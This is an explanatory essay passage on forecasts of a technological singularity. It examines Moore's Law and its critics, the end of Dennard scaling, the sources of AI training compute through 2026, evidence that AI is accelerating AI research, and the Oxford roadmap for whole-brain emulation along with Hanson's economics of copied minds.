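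Now take φ = 2, so that the growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity itself and dx/dt = kx². The easiest way to solve this is to follow 1/x instead of x. Its rate of change is −(1/x²) × kx², which is simply −k, so 1/x falls in a straight line from its starting value 1/x₀ and hits zero after a time 1/(kx₀). At that moment x is infinite:

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

If x₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 per year, growth begins at 10 per cent a year. The first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into ten years. An exponential starting at the same rate would grow by a factor of only 2.7 in those ten years.

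A small change to Kurzweil's model would make it reach infinity on a definite date. If computing speed rose with the square of knowledge, instead of in simple proportion to it, his first equation would become dW/dt = aW². He called simple proportion a conservative assumption, and it also keeps his model finite.

An exponential curve therefore doesn't provide a date by itself. It multiplies by the same amount in every equal interval, so it has no hockey stick, the point where a gentle slope turns suddenly upwards, which Grossman wrote that people at the Summit were looking for. The apparent bend moves if someone redraws the graph with a different vertical scale. All the dates in the table come from finding when the curve reaches the capacity of brains, and they mean something only if matching that capacity would matter.

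### Rattner's case for 2020

Rattner had engineering reasons for his forecast at the Summit. Wood recalled a series of breakthroughs likely to keep Moore's Law going until at least 2020, and ideas for extending it further.

Rattner also admitted that Moore's Law had in some sense ended the year before for transistors with silicon gates. (The gate turns the current on and off.) Grossman reported that Rattner went on to say Intel's engineers had reinvented the transistor with new materials, and that the company was looking at light and at quantum properties such as spin for the years after 2020. "The arc of Moore's law brings the singularity ever closer," Rattner concluded.

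His August keynote had been more specific about the devices. Intel was researching three-dimensional transistors to replace flat ones, and compound semiconductors to replace silicon in the channel that carries the current. Devices that did not depend on electric charge were further off. In the *Justin Rattner keynote transcript*, his colleague Mike Garner mentions electron spin, magnetic memory and molecular devices. Garner thought that CMOS, the standard way of making chips, would probably remain the platform, with the newer devices adding functions to it. Some of them might have more than two states, which would take computing beyond binary logic.

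Rattner's talk supports one part of Kurzweil's argument, since engineers had reached a limit and found a way around it. He was slightly more optimistic about chips than Kurzweil, who expected Moore's Law to end by 2019. But the new materials had extended the life of the same basic device rather than replacing it with a new technology, and Garner did not expect a clean replacement later either.

Rattner's forecast also ended too early to cover the 23 doublings that Kurzweil needed. If price-performance doubled every two years, it would double ten times from 2000 to 2020, and $1,000 would still buy less than a five-thousandth of a brain's computing power. The forecast would cover most of the 23 doublings only if price-performance doubled every year.

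### Would the doubling stop?

Moore did not expect his law to last. In *Keynote Transcript*, the text of a speech to chip engineers in San Francisco, Moore (2003) said that no physical quantity can keep changing exponentially forever. Two years later he estimated that the industry would reach a fundamental limit in another 10 to 20 years, and he did not expect nanotechnology to replace electronics in the foreseeable future.

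The physicist Theodore Modis made the general version of this objection, which Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a student project, summarises. Growth that looks exponential usually turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, as with world population and oil production. The standard equation for such a curve is

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

where r is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. While x is only 1 per cent of K, growth runs at 99 per cent of its initial rate, and no one could distinguish the curve from an exponential by looking at the data. A long record of steady doubling is therefore poor evidence about where the ceiling lies.

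Kurzweil accepted all of this for a single technology. But he replied that a new technology turns each S-curve into one more step of a continuing exponential, and that this had already happened at least four times. He knew the textbook example of rabbits that multiply in a new habitat until they run out of food, but he thought innovation draws on resources that do not run out in the same way, namely the tools produced by earlier innovation and the variety of human ingenuity and markets. He agreed that matter and energy limit computation, but thought this limit would not constrain it in the twenty-first century.

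This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that the end of Moore's Law must mean the end of progress in computing, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting dates. A new technology has replaced the old one in time on four occasions, but the next may not arrive in time or improve at the same pace as the last. A ten-year delay between technologies would make every date in the table ten years later.

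Moore's doubt about the singularity had little to do with whether chips would keep improving. He told IEEE Spectrum that he did not know why he was a sceptic, but he hinted at a reason. According to Stanford University, he thought machines would need far more than "just the intellectual capability" to match people.

### Had the law ever held?

The Finnish computer scientist Ilkka Tuomi disputed the argument's first step in his 2002 article *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*. He saw no point in debating when Moore's Law would end, because he thought it had never been valid.

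Part of his case is that the law's meaning changed. By the 1990s, people usually took it to mean that computing power doubled every 18 months. Moore denied saying this: "I said one year, and then two years". He thought a colleague at Intel got 18 months by combining the two-year rule for components with rising chip speeds. The figure nevertheless appeared on Intel's own website. What the law measured also changed, from the number of components on the cheapest chip to the number on the most complex one, then to processing power, and finally to the price of computing. Any of these might double regularly, but evidence for one is not evidence for another, and the argument for a singularity date shifts from component counts to the price of computing.

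Tuomi also checked the numbers. In 1975, Moore used a 16,384-bit memory chip to show that his first forecast had come true, but the chip did not have 64,000 components, and Intel soon withdrew it. Transistor counts in Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 of the 1980s, and every 54 months in the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Such differences compound, so doubling every year for forty years gives about 100 million times as many transistors as doubling every three years.

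Tuomi's figures support Moore's Law better than his conclusion suggests. Intel's first processor, in 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. Doubling every 18 months would have produced nearly 1.5 billion, far too many, while doubling every two years would have produced 52 million. Over the whole period the number doubled about every two years, much as Moore had said in 1975, though the law was a poor guide to any particular five years. Tuomi also points out that by the end most of the transistors were memory placed on the same chip.

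Kurzweil's choice of measure answers much of this criticism. He was tracking calculations per dollar across a century, and irregularities in one company's transistor counts do not affect that measure. But Moore's Law had authority because it was a simple count that engineers had watched for decades. Kurzweil's curve instead compares a census machine with a personal computer in a single unit, and uses 49 hand-picked machines to cover a hundred years. Tuomi's article does undermine confidence in the doubling time, on which the date chiefly depends.

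In March 2008, a member of the Extropy mailing list posted Tuomi's conclusion that Moore's Law had been a "deceptively exact way to express beliefs in technological determinism" (citta437, 2008, *An Abstract from Moore's Law by LIkka Tuomi*).

### From chips to everything else

Kurzweil applied his law to far more than computers, and Nordmann thought this was the worst part of Kurzweil's reasoning. In his IEEE essay, Nordmann accepted that Moore's Law had described semiconductors remarkably well, but he thought this was partly because the industry adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to meet it. Mollick (2006) describes the law as the standard example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which companies turn the forecast into a production target. Tuomi, however, denied that the law had driven the industry at all. If Nordmann was right, the regularity came from an industry working to a shared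 timetable, and there was no reason to expect it in biology or the study of thought.

His example was the connection of brains to computers. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits per minute by thought alone, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts extended the trend and concluded that by 2020 such communication would be as fast as speech. But two measurements are consistent with very different forecasts. A straight line through them gives about 170 bits per minute in 2020, or some 22 letters, while multiplying the rate by 20 every four years gives 1.4 million bits. Nordmann's own objection was that the trend left out what held the technique back, the tiring concentration that each bit demanded. Removing that obstacle would take a much better understanding of how thoughts correspond to events in the brain, and no one had a trend from which to predict progress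 in that understanding.

At the Summit Kurzweil conceded that not every technology grows exponentially. He claimed exponential growth only for fields that become information sciences, as he believed medicine was doing. His favourite example was the human genome project, which had read only 1 per cent of the genome after seven of its fifteen years. Critics thought it had failed, but the amount read was doubling every year and 1 per cent is less than seven doublings from 100 per cent, so the project finished on time.

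Genome sequencing is a good example of a trend like Moore's Law outside the chip industry, but it is a trend in measurement. Reading the genome did not tell biologists what most of it does. Nordmann had made the same point about devices that take many measurements from one drop of blood, since doctors already had more data than they could use. For the singularity, the question is whether understanding the brain is more like reading a genome or knowing what it means.

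One of Nordmann's readers, who signed himself TomC, gave a better reply than Kurzweil's. He wrote that a history of accelerating technology would support the idea of a singularity, but that the idea does not require one. It depends instead on whether people can muster enough processing power to produce an artificial intelligence that improves itself. That seems right, and it means Nordmann's criticism applies to the timetable but not to Good's argument. TomC's reply still depends entirely on whether people could use that processing power to produce such an intelligence.

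### The missing software

The strongest objection is that computer hardware had improved enormously without producing the artificial intelligence that researchers had hoped for. By Kurzweil's count in 2001, computer performance had doubled slightly more than 32 times since the first programmable machines, an improvement of more than four billion times. John McCarthy, who convened the first conference on artificial intelligence in 1956, had hoped to solve the problem in six months, but it remained unsolved in 2008. He told Grossman that the singularity was "nonsense".

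Programmers joked that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster, which Wood quoted as Wirth's law, after the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth. Crooked Timber's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) applied another version of the joke, "Intel giveth and Microsoft taketh away", to the whole economy, suggesting that it might absorb endless computing power without growing much faster.

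Wood's more serious point was that better hardware only delays the failure of a method that scales badly. If a program must try every combination of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the work, so a computer twice as fast can handle only one more choice in the same time. Twenty years of Moore's Law, at two years per doubling, would take the program from 50 choices to 60.

Better methods can speed up a computation more than better hardware can, as in Geordie Rose's factoring comparison. A supercomputer using the 1977 method would take ten years, while an Apple II from 1977 using a newer method would take three. Compared with the Apple II using the 1977 method, the newer method therefore gives more than three times the speedup that the supercomputer does.

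People drew different conclusions from this result. Yudkowsky, who reported Rose's calculation, said that on anything but a very easy problem in artificial intelligence he would rather have modern theory and an Apple II than 1970s theory and the supercomputer. Wood saw that forecasts based on hardware could then be wrong in either direction. Artificial intelligence might arrive decades after machines matched the brain if the right ideas were missing, or the computers of 2008 might already be enough if people had those ideas. Ben Goertzel took the second possibility seriously, and his date depended on effort and hardly at all on Moore's Law. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten years to the Singularity if we really try", and a year later he updated it to nine years if we really, really try.

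Factoring, however, was an easier problem to make progress on than general intelligence. Mathematicians could state the problem exactly, already had a method that worked, and could time each improvement. Nobody in 1977 or 2008 had a program for general intelligence that only needed to run faster. The comparison shows that software can improve enormously, but it doesn't help predict when a particular discovery will come.

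Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, based his 2011 case against Kurzweil on this uncertainty. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument. Allen saw three ways to get the software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a working copy of one, or an equivalent that researchers design from scratch. He thought all three unlikely by 2045. Science advances irregularly, and in his view neither brain research nor artificial intelligence was speeding up exponentially. He argued that progress slows because the more researchers learn about the brain, the more complexity they find. Even a perfect scan would not be enough to copy a brain, since researchers would still need to know how the scanned parts behave.

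In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil proposed copying the brain's design, first by slicing and scanning frozen brains and later by sending microscopic robots through the blood vessels of living ones. He expected the scanning instruments to improve exponentially, as genome sequencers had. As an alternative to copying a brain, he described training very large networks of simulated nerve cells, in combination with other methods, until they could learn from written documents.

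The scanning proposal does not answer Allen's objection that scans improve faster than understanding. The training proposal comes closer, because the designers of a network that learns do not need to understand in detail what it has learned. Allen was describing the field in 2011 when he judged that artificial intelligence was far from the goal, and a field can change quickly.

AI Impacts found that Allen's argument gave too little support for its central claims about the pace of research, which other experts disputed. Progress may be slow and much work may remain, but no one can tell whether 34 years is enough without comparable measures of both. Kurzweil had measured how fast computers were improving, but neither he nor Allen could say how many doublings away the necessary software was, or whether software improves by doubling.

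## Did faster computers bring machine intelligence after 2008?

By 2026 machines were doing skilled intellectual work, and building them had taken an enormous amount of computation. Only a small part of that computation came from Moore's Law. Chips improved more slowly after 2008 than Kurzweil had expected, and companies compensated by buying vast numbers of them and running them for months at a time.

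### Why clock speeds stopped rising

One kind of progress had already ended before the San Jose Summit. For thirty years smaller transistors had also been faster ones, and Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the reason in 1974. The heat that a transistor gives off as it switches is roughly

P = CV²f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it must move per volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches each second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4, so that twice as many transistors fit into the same area, and lower the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance falls by 1.4 and V² by 2, while the smaller transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then gives off half as much heat. There are twice as many of them, so the chip runs faster without getting any hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

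Dennard scaling, which let engineers fit more and faster transistors on a chip without producing more heat, broke down in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leak grows exponentially as engineers lower the voltage at which the transistor turns on. With the voltage stuck at around one volt, a smaller transistor on a faster clock gave off as much heat as before, so fitting twice as many on a chip doubled the heat. Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004. Its fastest desktop processors twenty years later ran at about 6 gigahertz.

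Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. This helps only where a job can be split up. If a fraction p of the work can be shared among n processors and the rest cannot, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

a rule that engineers call Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. With p at nine-tenths, a million processors still give a speedup of less than ten. Most programs suffer badly from this, but neural networks hardly do, because nearly all their work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and most of those multiplications can happen at the same time. Graphics processors, or GPUs, were already good at such work. Companies like Nvidia had designed them to colour millions of pixels at once for video games.

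The shift to parallel chips posed a problem for the speed explosion that Chalmers described, in which each generation of machines thinks faster than the last. Parallel chips let a machine run more computations at once, which helps less when each computation depends on the one before.

### Did Moore's Law last until 2020?

Rattner's forecast that Moore's Law would continue was roughly right. Nvidia's largest chip had 1.4 billion transistors in 2008 and 54 billion in 2020. That is a 39-fold increase, or a doubling about every 2.3 years, whereas doubling every two years would have given a 64-fold increase. The 2020 chip was also bigger, so the number of transistors per square millimetre grew more slowly, doubling every two and a half years.

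Intel, Rattner's company, did worse. It began selling chips with three-dimensional transistors in 2012, much as his August 2008 keynote had suggested, but its chips two generations later did not arrive in volume until 2019, about three years late. The compound semiconductors and spin devices that he and Garner discussed have not replaced silicon in ordinary processors.

Density has slowed further since 2020. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, announced in 2024, have 208 billion transistors, but these are split between two joined pieces of silicon, each about as large as the 2020 chip. That makes 104 billion apiece, not quite a doubling in four years, and the company's 2025 version had no more. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives counts of 3,500 transistors for the best circuits of 1972 and 114 billion for those of 2022. That works out at 25 doublings in fifty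 years, which appears to fit Moore's Law exactly, but the 2022 figure matches an Apple processor that also joins two pieces of silicon. Joining pieces raises the count without making each component cheaper, and cheaper components were the point of Moore's 1965 article.

Price-performance held up better. An earlier survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found that GPU speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers used. For the AI chips that companies bought between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI calculated growth of 49 per cent a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 2.3. Growth was only about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, and then speed per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's 2025 GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its 2016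 P100 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or 37 times as much per dollar.

Performance per dollar could improve faster than transistor density because designers devoted more and more of each chip to the multiplications that neural networks need. In 1975, Moore had thought this kind of cleverness was nearly exhausted.

Kurzweil expected that in 2023, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain, which he estimated at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's average, $1,000 bought at most about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second on sixteen-bit numbers, less than 1/200 of that. At the recent rate, the remaining eight doublings would take until about 2039. But the full capacity already cost only about $230,000, which any technology company building artificial intelligence could afford, so the date when it would fall to $1,000 no longer mattered much.

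### Where the computation came from

If the chips are never idle, the computation that goes into training an AI system is

money spent on chips × speed per dollar × length of the run

Moore's Law applies only to the middle term. Epoch AI's sales figures, in constant 2025 dollars, show how the first two terms compare across the industry.

| | First quarter of 2023 | Last quarter of 2025 | Growth |
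|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | $3.8 billion | $60 billion | 16-fold |
| Bit-operations per second per dollar | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.5-fold |
| Bit-operations per second bought | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 8.4 × 10²² | 40-fold |

Doubling every two years for the same 33 months would give a factor of 2.6, almost exactly the gain from better chips. If spending had stayed at its early-2023 level, the industry would have bought two and a half times as much computing instead of forty times. About 1.3 of the 5.3 doublings came from more computing per dollar and the other four from higher spending. The table covers chips for every purpose, including answering users' questions, so it measures the supply of computing and not the size of any one training run.

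Training runs have also grown longer and used more chips. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a student in Toronto, trained AlexNet on two gaming GPUs in five to six days. The network sorted photographs by what they showed, and it persuaded many researchers to take this approach seriously. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 language model, from 2024, took about 31 million chip-hours on up to 16,000 GPUs at once, which means at least eleven weeks. That run lasted about fourteen times as long and used about 8,000 times as many chips. Together these increased chip-hours by a factor of more than 100,000, before counting any improvement in the chips, while twelve years of Moore's Law gives a factor of 64.

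Spending on AI chips cannot keep growing at this rate, because two more 16-fold increases would bring it to about $60 trillion a year, roughly half of the world's economic output. Kurzweil was right, though, that rising spending would speed up the growth of computing.

Separately, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. The estimated gain is usually about threefold a year, though it varies with the tests used. At that rate, better algorithms would have contributed a factor of about 20 over the 33 months in the table, more than spending did and eight times as much as better chips.

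The timing of recent progress also suggests that chips did not determine how fast AI improved. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, when the value of the chips companies were buying had barely improved for over a year. The acceleration roughly coincided with models that work through a problem step by step before answering, and with heavier use of training by trial and error.

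### A design that nobody copied from the brain

A month after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, the journalist Markoff (2016) wrote in *When Is the Singularity?*, published in The New York Times, that the singularity would probably not come in his readers' lifetimes. His two main reasons were that biologists did not understand the basic mechanisms of intelligence, so computers had no good model to simulate, and that Moore's Law seemed about to stall. Both observations have held up fairly well, but his conclusion that there would be "no quick path to thinking machines" has not, because engineers found a path that needed neither a model of the brain nor a faster Moore's Law.

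A large language model begins as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. The training program feeds it a passage of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (or fragment of a word). A procedure called backpropagation then calculates which way to adjust each weight to make the actual next word more probable. The program makes these adjustments and repeats the process over trillions of words. In a later stage, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the program adjusts the weights to make responses that led to correct answers more likely.

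Nobody needs to know how the finished network solves a problem at any stage, so Allen's objection about the complexity of the brain did not stop engineers. They did borrow from neuroscience. The idea of an artificial nerve cell dates from the 1940s, and networks like AlexNet draw partly on studies of animal vision. But the major borrowings are old, and no scan or simulation of a particular brain supplied the design. The method that worked was close to the alternative that Kurzweil had mentioned in 2001.

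By late 2026 the resulting systems do long pieces of skilled work with little help. A common measure is the length of task a model can reliably finish, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives about four minutes of software work for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, managed at least sixteen hours, close to the limit of what the test could measure. In the first weeks of a security project, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. When asked to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, it made the program 52 times faster on average. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

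Claude was not yet Good's ultraintelligent machine, because Anthropic still saw a large gap in Claude's ability to decide which goals are worth pursuing. But the speedup test is close to what Good had in mind, because the machine's task is to improve the making of machines.

### Has Good's feedback loop begun?

Claude's share of the code that Anthropic added to its own software rose from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. By then a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, because it measures lines of code, not their quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people could produce about four times as much with the best model as without AI, which Anthropic also thought was somewhat high.

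Such impressions call for caution. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, had found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source programmers down. Newer models appear to speed them up, but METR no longer considers its original trial design reliable.

In September Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure that covers AI research beyond writing code, using a scale from Epoch AI. A model "leads" a piece of work if it does most of it while people give high-level instructions and supervise. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March, and at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so the rise is more informative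 than the exact level.

As an example of what leading can involve, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

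All this shows AI doing AI research. It is harder to establish whether AI now improves faster as a result, and the best evidence comes from outsiders. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their central estimate was that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times their earlier pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

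That estimate is less certain than it looks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help rival developers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public.

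Amdahl's law shows how eight times the code, perhaps four times the output and twice the progress could all be true, though they measure different things. If 57 per cent of the work went eight times as fast and the rest stayed the same, the whole would go twice as fast. Even if that 57 per cent took no time, the whole would go only 2.3 times as fast. For a greater speedup, AI would have to take over the remaining work.

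So the loop exists, in the sense that AI is speeding up its own improvement. An explosion requires the pace to keep increasing, whereas a research programme that doubles its speed and stays there makes a steady two years of progress every year. Two years of data from one company are not enough to show whether Yudkowsky's average, the number of further improvements that each improvement sets off, is above 1.

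### Do ideas get harder to find?

Thorstad thinks the improvements will dwindle. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Moore's Law is among his best examples. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, and the doubling continued only because companies kept adding people and money. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the problems themselves get harder, no matter who works on them.

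Thorstad also disputes Chalmers's assumption that a more intelligent designer would produce proportionately more intelligent machines. Chalmers's example was that Turing designed a computer even though he was only somewhat better at design than an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He adds that it conflates intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

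The reply to the fishing argument is that ideas do get harder to find, but perhaps too slowly to prevent an explosion. An 18-fold rise in effort over 43 years of two-year doublings means that each doubling of the transistor count took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If machines did the research, and each doubling of their ability also doubled the amount they did in a month, each doubling would take 1.14/2, or 0.57, times as long as the last. If the first took a year, all the later ones together would take less than a year and a half, an explosion despite the diminishing returns. Thorstad recognises that several models of explosive growth already include declining research productivity, but answers that advocates still need strong evidence for their other assumptions. This objection is stronger. If each doubling of ability added only 10 per cent to the research done, because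 people still had to choose the problems or the experiments had to wait for chips, each doubling would take slightly longer than the last.

Bostrom expresses the same dispute as a formula in which the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of the next step. Thorstad and his critics agree that the difficulty rises, but disagree about whether the effort can rise faster. The 14 per cent figure comes from chips, and nobody has a comparable record for AI research, which may be easier or harder.

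Another of Thorstad's arguments has lost some force. He observes that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasts and similar measures, and he asks believers to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. Chess and Go ratings are a poor choice because they are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in odds. The length of task that AI can finish is a fair candidate for the measure he wants. It rose from four minutes to twelve hours in two years, a factor of 180. However, it covers mainly software, and spending on chips was also growing exponentially over the same period. The increase therefore reflects both money and better methods, and does not establish what machines could do for themselves.

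His warning about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Factories, power stations and chip plants take years to build, however fast the research goes, and a single slow step can hold up everything else. Anthropic says a shortage of chips or electricity could stall its own trend, although it thinks a stall is unlikely. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A year is short compared with the decades in Thorstad's examples, but the feedback loop could strengthen considerably in that time if the share of research that AI leads keeps rising as it did between March and August 2026, although Claude still carried out none of the research with full autonomy.

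## Why was brain simulation expected to lead to machine intelligence?

The language models of the 2020s owe little to the anatomy of any brain, but in 2008 copying a brain looked to some people like the surest way to build a thinking machine. Nobody knew how to write a program with general intelligence. The brain already had it, and a copy might think even if the people who made it did not understand how. The argument has five steps:

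1. The brain is a physical system, and its behaviour follows from the way its parts affect one another.
2. Below some level of detail, the particulars make no difference to what the brain does.
3. Instruments can measure one brain down to that level.
4. A computer can calculate how all the measured parts change from moment to moment.
5. That computer would behave as the original brain does, and would therefore be as intelligent.

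Several sceptics about the singularity accepted the first step. In Ross's abridged version of the IEEE report, Brooks described people as machines built from biomolecules and saw no reason in principle why the same rules could not run in silicon and steel. Koch and Tononi (2008), in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, held that even consciousness needs nothing beyond mathematics, logic and the laws of nature. Most of the dispute was about the middle three steps.

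### The Oxford roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, worked out what those steps would take, drawing on a workshop that their institute had held in Oxford the year before. They began by separating emulation from simulation. Suppose that a brain in state x receives the input I, moves to a new state and produces the output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original system, while an emulation must also produce them by following the same internal rule. For example, a program that looks up sums in a stored table simulates a pocket calculator, while one that reproduces the logic of the calculator's circuits emulates it. An emulated brain's behavior would soon diverge from the original's, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, but it should stay within the range of what the original might have done.

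The rule f is local, meaning that what a nerve cell does next depends on its own condition and the signals that reach it. Researchers would therefore need a complete list of parts and connections, and a rule for each kind of part, but they would not need to know why a piece of the brain is structured as it is. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that some understanding is necessary, if only to tell which data matter.

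The most practical way to scan a brain destroys it. Technicians would fix the tissue with chemicals or by freezing, cut it into very thin slices, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Since the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, the workshop chose a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A brain of 1.4 litres contains about 1.1 × 10²¹ blocks of that size, and a microscope of the time recorded about a million a second. Even if only a tenth of the brain needed such detail, one microscope would take 3.5 million years. Sandberg and Bostrom imagined a thousand microscopes with a thousand beams each, which would finish in less than four years. The chip industry was already developing multi-beam machines for its own purposes.

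Next, software would have to turn the pictures into a model by tracing every fibre, finding every synapse (the junction where one cell signals to another) and working out how each part behaves. People tracing cell membranes by hand needed an hour or two per cubic micrometre, and at that rate a whole brain would take more than a hundred billion years. Automation could plausibly handle the tracing. Working out behaviour from pictures was, in Sandberg and Bostrom's words, the "hardest and currently least understood issue". Some synapses are silent because they lack one kind of receptor, yet they look like working ones in an electron micrograph. A perfect wiring diagram could therefore include connections that carry no signal. Chemical stains might reveal the missing receptors, but they would complicate the scan.

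Finally, a computer would have to run the model. The cost depends greatly on how detailed the model is, as some of the roadmap's eleven levels show. Each year given is the earliest in which $1 million would buy enough processing speed.

| What the model follows | Memory (terabytes) | Speed (FLOP/s) | Year, on the supercomputer trend | Year, on the ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of cells | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
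| Each cell and the pulses it fires | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of every part of each cell | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| The same, plus the cell's small-molecule chemistry | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| The same, plus proteins and gene activity | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| Every single molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

The figure for the electrical model assumes 10¹¹ cells, each divided into about 10⁴ compartments, with a thousand operations per compartment at each of 10,000 time steps a second. The entry for pulses looks too low, because its inputs of 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations and a thousand steps a second multiply to 10¹⁹. Correcting it would make the date in that row four to six years later.

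In an informal poll, most people at the workshop thought that an emulation would need to model the brain at a level of detail somewhere between pulses and small-molecule chemistry. The computing speed required varies by a factor of ten million across that range, so the date when computers become fast enough varies by 25 years on the faster trend or 45 on the slower one. Kurzweil's forecast could tolerate a thousandfold error in his estimate of the brain's computing power, but this uncertainty about biology is much larger.

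Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if electrical models are enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. On the slower trend, only a project with a billion dollars to spend on computers would meet that date. It could start in 2049, 19 years before a project with a smaller budget. All these dates are for hardware alone and assume that Moore's Law continues. Nobody had a similar trend to predict how quickly researchers would learn to infer a synapse's behaviour from an image of it.

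### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Hanson had taken part in the workshop. When the roadmap appeared, he wrote on his blog Overcoming Bias that emulation was more likely than any other approach to produce artificial intelligence, and that it would probably set off the next singularity too. He had already argued in IEEE Spectrum that the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century was to copy the brain rather than try to understand the mind. He expected fast enough computers and scanners in a few decades, but thought good models of every type of neuron part might take longer. Researchers already had adequate models of some parts after modest effort, and Hanson saw no reason to expect the rest to be harder. That inference is weak, since researchers may well have started with the easiest parts.

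The economic argument is that brain emulations would be cheap to copy. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the next copy only millions, and the millionth perhaps thousands or less. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for skilled workers would affect almost everything. By comparison, Hanson thought even radical nanotechnology would only make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and manufacturing was less than a tenth of the American economy.

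Hanson pictured jobs as a landscape, with the work people do best on high ground and the work machines do better under a rising sea. Normally machines take over a few jobs at a time and make the remaining ones more valuable, as mass-produced cars raised the pay of car designers while ruining saddle makers. But emulations would have much the same abilities as people, so once they became slightly cheaper than human workers, they would flood a wide plateau of jobs almost at once.

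Growth would then speed up for three reasons. A factory can make a computer much faster than a family can raise and educate a worker. The cost of labour would fall as quickly as the cost of computing. And a faster-growing economy would spend more on improving computers, which would make labour cheaper still.

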